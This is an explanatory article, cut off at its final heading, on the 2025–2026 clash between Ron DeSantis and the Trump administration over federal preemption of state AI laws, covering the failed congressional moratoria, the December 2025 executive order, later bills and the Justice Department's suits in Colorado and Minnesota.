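# Ron DeSantis and the Trump administration's dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

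## Federal attempts to override state AI laws in 2025

From late 2025, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and President Donald Trump's administration disagreed over whether states should write their own laws on artificial intelligence. Trump wanted a single, light national standard and ordered federal agencies to act against state laws he considered too burdensome, while DeSantis wanted Florida to adopt its own rules, called an AI Bill of Rights. The Florida Senate passed DeSantis's bill, but the state House would not take it up, largely because its speaker, Daniel Perez, sided with Trump, according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the states and Florida had not enacted the bill. The Florida House's new speaker, Sam Garrison, had urged the chamber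 to treat AI's dangers as urgent, as Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*.

### Preemption

Trump wanted to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. It can also do so by implication, if a company could not obey both the federal and the state rule, or if federal regulation covers a field so completely that it leaves the states no room. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law, and in 2025 Congress had passed no broad statute on AI.

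A president acting alone generally cannot fill that gap. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI*, so it binds federal officials but not state legislatures. Federal agencies can write rules that have the force of law and displace state law, but only where Congress has clearly delegated the power to make them, as Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* explains. Anyone who wanted to override state AI laws broadly therefore had to start with Congress.

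### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, which House Republicans wrote into Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The bill moved under a budget procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority, so the moratorium needed no Democratic votes if Republicans stayed united. After the House passed it, the Senate Commerce Committee changed the moratorium into a condition that states would have to meet to receive a share of $500 million in new funds for the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws already in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration were at stake.

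Microsoft and Meta made the measure their top priority, and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Some Republicans opposed it from the start. A majority of the party's governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against it, as did a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The handful of Republican dissenters in Congress feared the spread of deepfakes (realistic AI-made impersonations), job losses and intrusion on states' rights.

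Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tried to save the moratorium by agreeing on a modified version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn abandoned the deal after a weekend and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. The rest of the bill then passed 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

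The 99 to 1 vote understates the Senate's support for the moratorium. Democrats were united against it and Republicans had only a slim majority, so a small rebellion was enough to defeat it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Once that was clear, senators who had favored the moratorium had little reason to keep backing it, and nearly all of them must have voted to drop it. The vote does establish that the measure could not pass even under the procedure most favorable to it.

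Supporters of preemption tried again in November. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of a "patchwork" of fifty state regimes, and Sacks led a late push to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted on December 4 that the provision's text was unclear, so it is hard to tell how closely it followed the summer's moratorium. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors again opposed the idea. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, but said its backers were looking for others. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "a terrible provision" and was glad to see it dropped, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to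 Block State AI Laws*. Negotiators released the compromise bill the following Sunday night, and the technology news site MeriTalk found no preemption of state AI laws in its more than 3,000 pages.

DeSantis had announced his AI Bill of Rights on December 4, between Scalise's concession and the release of the text. Early on Monday, December 8, Trump said he would override state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had twice declined to do so by statute. Trump's announcement came during the week that Perez had set aside for Florida House committees to study AI. Route Fifty's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) describes how the dispute between the president and the governor dominated that week.

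### The December order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not directly strike down any state law. In *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), the law firm Ropes & Gray divides the order's plan into a first stage of agency action and lawsuits under existing law and a second stage of asking Congress for new law.

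Section 1 gives the president's reasons, chiefly the cost to companies of obeying many different state laws. Section 2, a single sentence, commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." Most of what follows uses this policy as its standard. Officials are to look for state laws that conflict with it, and reasonable people could disagree about whether nearly any law does.

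Section 3 gave Attorney General Pam Bondi 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy in section 2. She created it on January 9, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). If the Task Force wins a case, the court can forbid the state to enforce its law, but conflict with the president's policy is not itself a legal ground for doing so. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom wrote that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time" and are likely to be long and complex.

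The argument about interstate commerce relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has not used that power. Courts almost always strike down state laws that openly favor local firms, but they usually uphold laws that treat local and outside firms alike, unless the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs the local benefit. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. An AI law that applies equally to every company doing business in the state would probably fall under the same lenient test.

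Section 4 required the Secretary of Commerce to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation of existing state AI laws that identifies "onerous" laws and those the Task Force should consider suing over. The order does not define "onerous," but the list must at least include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Being on the list does not invalidate a law, but much else in the order depends on the list, including the condition on BEAD money. Commerce missed the March 11, 2026 deadline.

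Under Section 5, states could lose money from BEAD, a program of about $42.5 billion that Congress created to bring fast and affordable internet service to every American household. The order gave Commerce the same 90 days to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after networks are built, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." These funds became very large when the Trump administration rewrote the program's rules and construction spending plummeted. *New BEAD*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, estimates them at over $20 billion, almost half the program. The notice would not affect the money for building networks.

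It is uncertain how far federal law allows the administration to put this condition on BEAD money. Congress may attach conditions to money that it offers the states. In the best-known example, it withheld a small part of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1987. But Congress must state such conditions clearly, they must bear some relation to the purpose of the money, and the sum at stake must not be so large that a state has no real choice. An agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter that Congress had already identified the eligible uses of non-deployment funds, and they feared that the coming guidance would depart from the statute. The BEAD law is about internet access, so the administration needs to connect state AI laws to that purpose.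 The order tries to do this by requiring the notice to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. It also revives, with far more money at stake, the funding condition that the Senate had removed from the budget bill five months earlier. Courts are wary of reading much into a failed provision, but its removal does little to support the claim that Congress wanted this condition.

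A second part of section 5 has drawn less notice but reaches further. It directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may reserve them for states that have not enacted a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs. The order sets no deadline for this review. For Florida this was arguably the more immediate risk, because the grant review covers laws that a state has yet to pass, while the Commerce evaluation covers "existing" laws and the order makes no provision for updating it. Florida's 60-day legislative session was due to open on January 13, 2026, so a bill passed near its end would have come too late for a Commerce list published on time.

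The next two sections of the order rely on federal agencies. Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The 90-day deadline for doing so starts only when the Commerce list is published. A binding FCC standard could displace a state's own disclosure rules, but only if Congress has given the FCC authority over AI models, and the order cites no statute that does.

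Section 7 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." The reasoning is roughly that a company would deceive its customers, and so break federal law, if it obeyed a state law that made its model's answers less truthful. Since the company could not obey both laws, the federal one would prevail. Trump's example in section 1 is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he claimed might compel models to produce false results. Even if this reasoning is right, it covers only laws that actually require untruthful outputs. A policy statement also only announces how an agency interprets a statute, so a state could ignore it until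 a court agreed with the FTC.

### What the exceptions cover

Section 8 directs the president's advisers on AI and on science to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. It sets no deadline, and the White House published its proposals in March 2026. This is the only section with exceptions. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting" otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state government's own purchasing and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined."

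These exceptions restrict only what two advisers may recommend to Congress. Sections 3 through 7 contain nothing similar, so under the order's text the Task Force may sue a state over a child safety law, Commerce may list a data center law as onerous, and a state may lose broadband money over either. The Mondaq note also describes the exceptions as part of the legislative proposal.

The exceptions in section 8 give states no legal protection from the rest of the order. Section 9 provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so section 8 binds the advisers only for as long as the president wants it to. Congress can also ignore the recommendation and preempt as much or as little as it likes. The exceptions may still matter politically, because the administration would look foolish suing over a child safety law after promising to spare such laws.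 Parts of DeSantis's plan, such as its rules on data centers, dealt with subjects on the list of exceptions, which gave Florida a political argument for being left alone.

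## The Trump administration's case for one national rule

The Trump administration argues that an AI company cannot reasonably comply with fifty states' AI laws at once. Announcing the December order on social media, Trump wrote that a company could not get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something." In March 2026, David Sacks warned of a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes," according to Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. According to the order's preamble, start-ups suffer most, presumably because they cannot afford a compliance lawyer for every state.

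The administration also worries that a few large states will set AI policy for the rest. AI companies usually offer one model nationwide, so a strict law in California can change what people get in Texas or Florida, whose voters have no say in it. Sacks argued in December 2025 that AI is inherently interstate commerce, since a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. The White House later called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications," according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). This argument works better in Congress, which can regulate interstate commerce, than in the courts, where the dormant Commerce Clause probably gives it little force.

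The case for urgency rests on competition with China. In a March 20, 2026 statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen said that Congress must act to "beat China in the global AI race" and welcomed a plan to give innovators "much-needed certainty." Ted Cruz has argued that light federal regulation in the 1990s let American internet companies lead the world, and that AI should be regulated the same way. The House leaders did not estimate how much state laws slow American developers, which would be hard to do.

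### How large the patchwork is

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. The measures vary widely and include rules for state agencies, limits on deepfakes, and a Montana "right to compute" law that protects AI users from regulation.

Far fewer laws apply to the companies that build AI. By March 2026, only Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had passed laws governing AI across the private sector, according to Kim and O'Brien. Three states have laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026. None of the three requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model, let alone the fifty approvals Trump described.

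These three laws are similar but not identical. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that meets New York's reporting deadline would also meet California's. The New York law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out start-ups.

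Colorado has since weakened the AI law that Trump cited as an example of harmful state legislation. The 2024 AI Act would have required businesses to conduct annual impact assessments and run risk management programs if they used AI in decisions about hiring, lending, housing or health care (Kraus, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, 2026). On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notice requirements. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

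The patchwork claim is therefore weak as a description of current law. It is stronger as a forecast, since states were considering far more AI bills than they had passed. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about large states. If companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, they face roughly one set of rules rather than fifty, and the dispute is really about who writes them.

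### The White House framework of March 2026

The main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it would have removed state rules without replacing them. Marsha Blackburn argued at the time that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The White House replied on March 20, 2026, with a three-page framework of legislative recommendations.

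The White House asked Congress for a law that would not let states regulate AI development, penalize developers when someone else used their models to break the law, or "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. Kraus thinks the last restriction may be aimed at laws like Colorado's, because they require extra paperwork from an employer who uses AI in a hiring decision but not from one who makes the same decision without it.

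Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested extending the rule further, to state laws "banning particular verticals," or lines of business. He was responding to a New York bill that would make operators liable for chatbots that practice professions such as law without authorization. Nevada and Illinois already prohibit unlicensed AI therapy. The rule does not seem to cover such laws, since a human who practices without a license also breaks the law.

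States would keep their "generally applicable" laws, including those on children, fraud and consumer protection. They would also keep rules for their own use of AI and their zoning power over data centers. The zoning exception is surprising if the goal is to beat China. Local resistance has already delayed or blocked some data centers, and Kraus thinks it could significantly slow American AI progress if it spreads.

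The framework only partly answers the objection that nothing would replace state rules. To protect children, the White House proposed federal requirements for age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, tools for parents, and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Under the framework, states could no longer regulate AI development, but the White House proposed little to replace their rules beyond giving national security agencies the expertise to understand advanced models. It also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

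### Utah's HB 286 and the promise on child safety

The framework's exception for "generally applicable" laws may be narrower than the December order's exception for child safety laws. Kraus explains that in some legal contexts, the phrase means laws that cover a subject without deliberately targeting it. A ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers such images whether or not someone used AI to make them. A child safety law written specifically for chatbots might not qualify, and Congress could then preempt it while still following the framework.

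The White House had already opposed one state bill of this kind, Utah's HB 286. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill," according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet that obtained the letter.

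Sacks had earlier assured the public that preemption "would not apply to generally applicable state laws," such as those requiring online platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material. HB 286 singled out AI companies, so the letter did not strictly contradict him, but people who thought he had promised to spare all child safety laws had reason to feel misled. The White House may have objected mainly to the bill's general safety plans. If so, it could have asked Fiefia to drop them and keep the part about children.

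A White House official told The Daily Signal that the administration supports AI regulation that protects minors and that reports to the contrary were "fatally flawed." Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which supports child safety laws for AI, suspected that the White House wanted to keep state laws weak so that a weak national standard would look adequate. He was guessing at the motive, but HB 286 relied mostly on disclosure, and it would be hard to design a much lighter rule that had any effect.

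### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that paired preemption with substantial federal rules. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. "Development" covers what a company does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

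The draft would not override generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, or any law about what happens once a model is available for use. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, it would therefore leave alone state laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems built for continuing, human-like conversations that can simulate a relationship. DeSantis's proposed rules for such chatbots would probably have survived.

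Instead of following the state laws, large developers of advanced models would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check twice a year whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The audit requirement and the ban on state laws would both expire after three years, so Congress would have to reconsider them together.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising it and in July released a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development altogether, while the new bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic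 risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about what would happen to laws already in force. State laws protecting minors would stand. The bill would also replace the state laws with some federal regulation, including a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

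### Blackburn's negotiations

Blackburn wanted a different trade. In March 2026 she released her own 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would have left generally applicable state laws in place and let states protect minors more strongly than the federal rules did. Axios' *Scoop* reported that in June she led talks with the White House on a package that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for age verification, KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in their voice and likeness, so that they could act against AI replicas.

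The negotiators never made clear which state laws they would preempt. Blackburn's spokesperson ruled out "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." According to *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), her office described the plan as "subject-matter" preemption, under which states would lose power only over the topics in the package. If so, it would have done nearly the reverse of the Obernolte and Trahan draft. States could have kept their laws on catastrophic risk, but their laws on deepfakes and children's online safety could have been preempted.

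Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supports relief from state AI laws but urged the White House to refuse the deal because it would reduce Americans' free speech online. He argued that under KOSA, platforms would suppress lawful posts or put them behind age checks because they could not know what a regulator would later consider reasonable care. Under the NO FAKES Act, platforms would have an incentive to delete posts before reviewing them, and the burden of getting satire and memes restored would fall on users.

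Loesel also expected the rumored app store rules to make adults prove their identity even to download a weather app. Courts have blocked some age verification laws, as he says, but in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision weakens the constitutional objection to age checks for sexual content, but it does not settle whether a government may require them for every app.

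### Preemption in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On September 30, Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would have let people sue over deepfakes, which reopened their quarrel over AI rules (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

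The FRONTIER Act was still the leading bill in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The publication's survey of federal preemption efforts mentions no preemption provision in the year's defense bill. The FRONTIER bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.

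Trump's own position was unclear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might accept a modest federal standard, but these remarks do not suggest he would sign a strict one.

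Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. A Democratic Congress has little reason to preempt state laws without strong federal rules to replace them, and Trump can veto rules he considers too strong. Trahan's floor would be especially hard for him to accept because companies would still have to obey California's laws wherever they were stricter, which is much of what he has been trying to prevent.

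## DeSantis's case for state regulation and the Republicans who shared it

Between December 2025 and June 2026, DeSantis argued that a president cannot override state law by executive order, that dislike of California's laws was no reason to take away Florida's powers, and that preemption without federal rules would be a gift to large technology companies. He also brought parents to his events to describe how chatbots had harmed their children.

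### Whether an executive order can override state law

On December 8, 2025, after Trump announced the coming order, DeSantis wrote on X that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," but that Congress "could, theoretically," do so (Michigan Public, *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, 2025). A week later, at a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida, he said he was not worried about the order "because it doesn't apply against the states directly" (Orlando Weekly).

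He was right about the law. Bullock (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, and adds that the order does not even purport to preempt anything. But the order works through lawsuits and funding conditions, so a state could keep its AI law and still lose grants or spend years in court. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risks, told NPR that the order would make states afraid to act even if courts overturned all of it.

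DeSantis considered the possibility of a lawsuit but did not expect one against Florida, partly because he thought the order encouraged states to do much of what he was proposing, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*. That misreads the order, because its exceptions for subjects like child safety apply only to the advice to Congress.

DeSantis expected to win if the Justice Department sued, because he believed Florida would be acting within its Tenth Amendment rights. That amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. But the dormant Commerce Clause derives from a power the Constitution does give it, so the amendment is a weak defense against a suit based on that clause. Florida would do better to argue that its law treated local and outside companies alike.

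DeSantis was less consistent about Congress. On December 4 he had called a ten-year moratorium an "overreach" that might be unconstitutional, according to Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’*. His objection has some legal basis. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order state legislatures not to pass a law. It has to regulate private parties or give them rights, which then override conflicting state laws. A moratorium with no federal rules attached looks rather like such an order. Its defenders could reply that it gives companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, much as Congress did for airlines when it deregulated fares. Whether courts would have upheld a moratorium might therefore have depended on its wording.

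### How a suit against a state AI law would run

The Justice Department would sue in federal district court and probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case proceeds. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, the department could win easily only against a law that favored local firms, such as one exempting Florida companies from Florida's chatbot rules. Bullock notes that even supporters of these suits usually concede that the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate this way.

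Against other laws, the department would have to show that the burden on commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, the test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* in 1970. Arizona lost that case because it wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, and could point only to a benefit for its own growers. The Court said that the case did not involve a safety law, and that it had long accepted local regulation of safety.

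The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that state AI laws could fail the *Pike* test because they were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock thinks this is a policy judgment that courts will leave to legislatures. In the 2023 case on California's pork rules, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." The Court upheld those rules even though they affected producers in other states, which also weakens the complaint that California's AI laws shape the products sold in Florida.

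The order's other legal theories are not obviously better. Few federal regulations deal with AI, so there is little for state laws to conflict with. A company that found a conflict could sue on its own, but as of December 2025 Bullock knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws. The FCC's authority covers telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the FCC's statute "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

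The FTC theory depends on showing that a state law forces companies to deceive their customers. Colorado's original AI law prohibited only discrimination that was already "unlawful," and it did not require false answers. A company could also avoid deceiving customers by explaining how its system worked.

### The threat to grants

Bullock considers the funding conditions the part of the order most likely to change what states do, but thinks nobody can say with confidence whether they are legal. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and did not authorize the administration to withhold it over AI policy. A recent precedent also favors the states. In 2025 the Transportation Department required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of receiving its grants, and in November a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the condition unlawful. The court found that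 the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

States would have a harder time challenging BEAD decisions in court, because Congress exempted those decisions from the statute that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. In suits under the BEAD law, courts may overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would probably have to argue that the administration had gone so far outside the BEAD law that these limits did not apply, and courts rarely accept that argument.

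The review of other grants could involve far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Most of these grants are probably safe because Congress tied them to unrelated purposes, but a state cannot easily tell in advance which ones are safe.

The threat also affects some states more than others. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry of the conservative Heritage Foundation pointed out during the 2025 moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. Republican politicians also have more reason than Democrats to avoid a quarrel with Trump. The order may therefore put the most pressure on Republican states, even though Trump justified it largely by complaining about Democratic ones. DeSantis's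 assurance that the order did not apply to states directly was little help to legislators worried about losing funding or angering Trump.

### What the administration did under the order

The Justice Department first went to court over a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had sued on April 9. It argued, among other claims, that the law violated the dormant Commerce Clause by reaching beyond Colorado and burdening commerce too heavily, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

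In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) instead argued that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, even though that is the first ground the order suggests and xAI had already raised it in the case. The omission fits Bullock's low opinion of that argument's chances, though the department's lawyers may simply have thought equal protection the better claim against this particular law.

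On April 27 Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The pause was to last until two weeks after he ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, so it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Colorado replaced the law in May. In July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws, and it still singled out the repealed Colorado law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

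The department's second intervention, in Minnesota, concerned a law much closer to what DeSantis wanted. Minnesota prohibits websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" pictures of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. Legislators had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued in July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment and would make a company liable even if it had tried to prevent the images. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) described it as support for xAI. The department took no position on whether to block the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

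The district court refused to block the ban in September, holding that Minnesota had an evident interest in curbing such images and that xAI had undercut its claim of irreparable harm by waiting nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in early October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). DeSantis had talked about a Commerce Clause suit from the Justice Department, but the Minnesota case suggests that Florida should worry at least as much about a free speech suit from a company.

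The administration made less progress on the Commerce list and the BEAD money. On April 29, seven weeks after the deadline, Commerce had still not published its list of onerous state laws, according to Cooper and colleagues. In June Arielle Roth, head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency said further guidance was not coming soon, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. On September 30 six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, were still pressing for the guidance, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA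 on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

So the administration was holding up the money for states in general, not just for those with AI laws it disliked. In November California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding but disputed the conditions, which concerned broadband rather than AI. The state wanted to keep enforcing its net neutrality rules and its requirement that a phone company serve every household in its area, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

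The order did not stop states from legislating. In ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and that Republicans sponsored some of them. The Justice Department had already joined the Colorado case when the story ran in June, though it joined a company's suit rather than bringing its own. The story was therefore not quite right to report no sign that the White House had enforced the order in court or by withholding money.

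DeSantis's prediction that Florida would not be a target remains untested. Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case involved Florida, but Florida had not enacted the AI Bill of Rights, so the Justice Department had no such law to challenge. If Florida passes the bill, the Minnesota filing is a reason to doubt that the department would stay out merely because a law protects people from sexual exploitation.

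### California's laws and Florida's powers

DeSantis argued on federalist grounds that Congress was punishing Florida for California's choices. In Jupiter he said he did not want California passing "woke" AI rules either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights." He added that technology companies already leaned that way without California telling them to.

This is a good reply to a blanket moratorium, which would have barred every state from regulating AI to stop a few. But it does not answer the administration's complaint that a few large states end up setting AI policy for the rest. If Florida can regulate AI, so can California, and DeSantis would have to accept that as a consequence of federalism or propose a way to limit one state's influence on the others.

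Congress could limit state AI regulation without stopping Florida from regulating AI. The draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which preempted only laws on how companies develop models, would have restricted California much more than Florida, because DeSantis was mainly interested in how people use AI and where companies build data centers.

### The charge of "amnesty"

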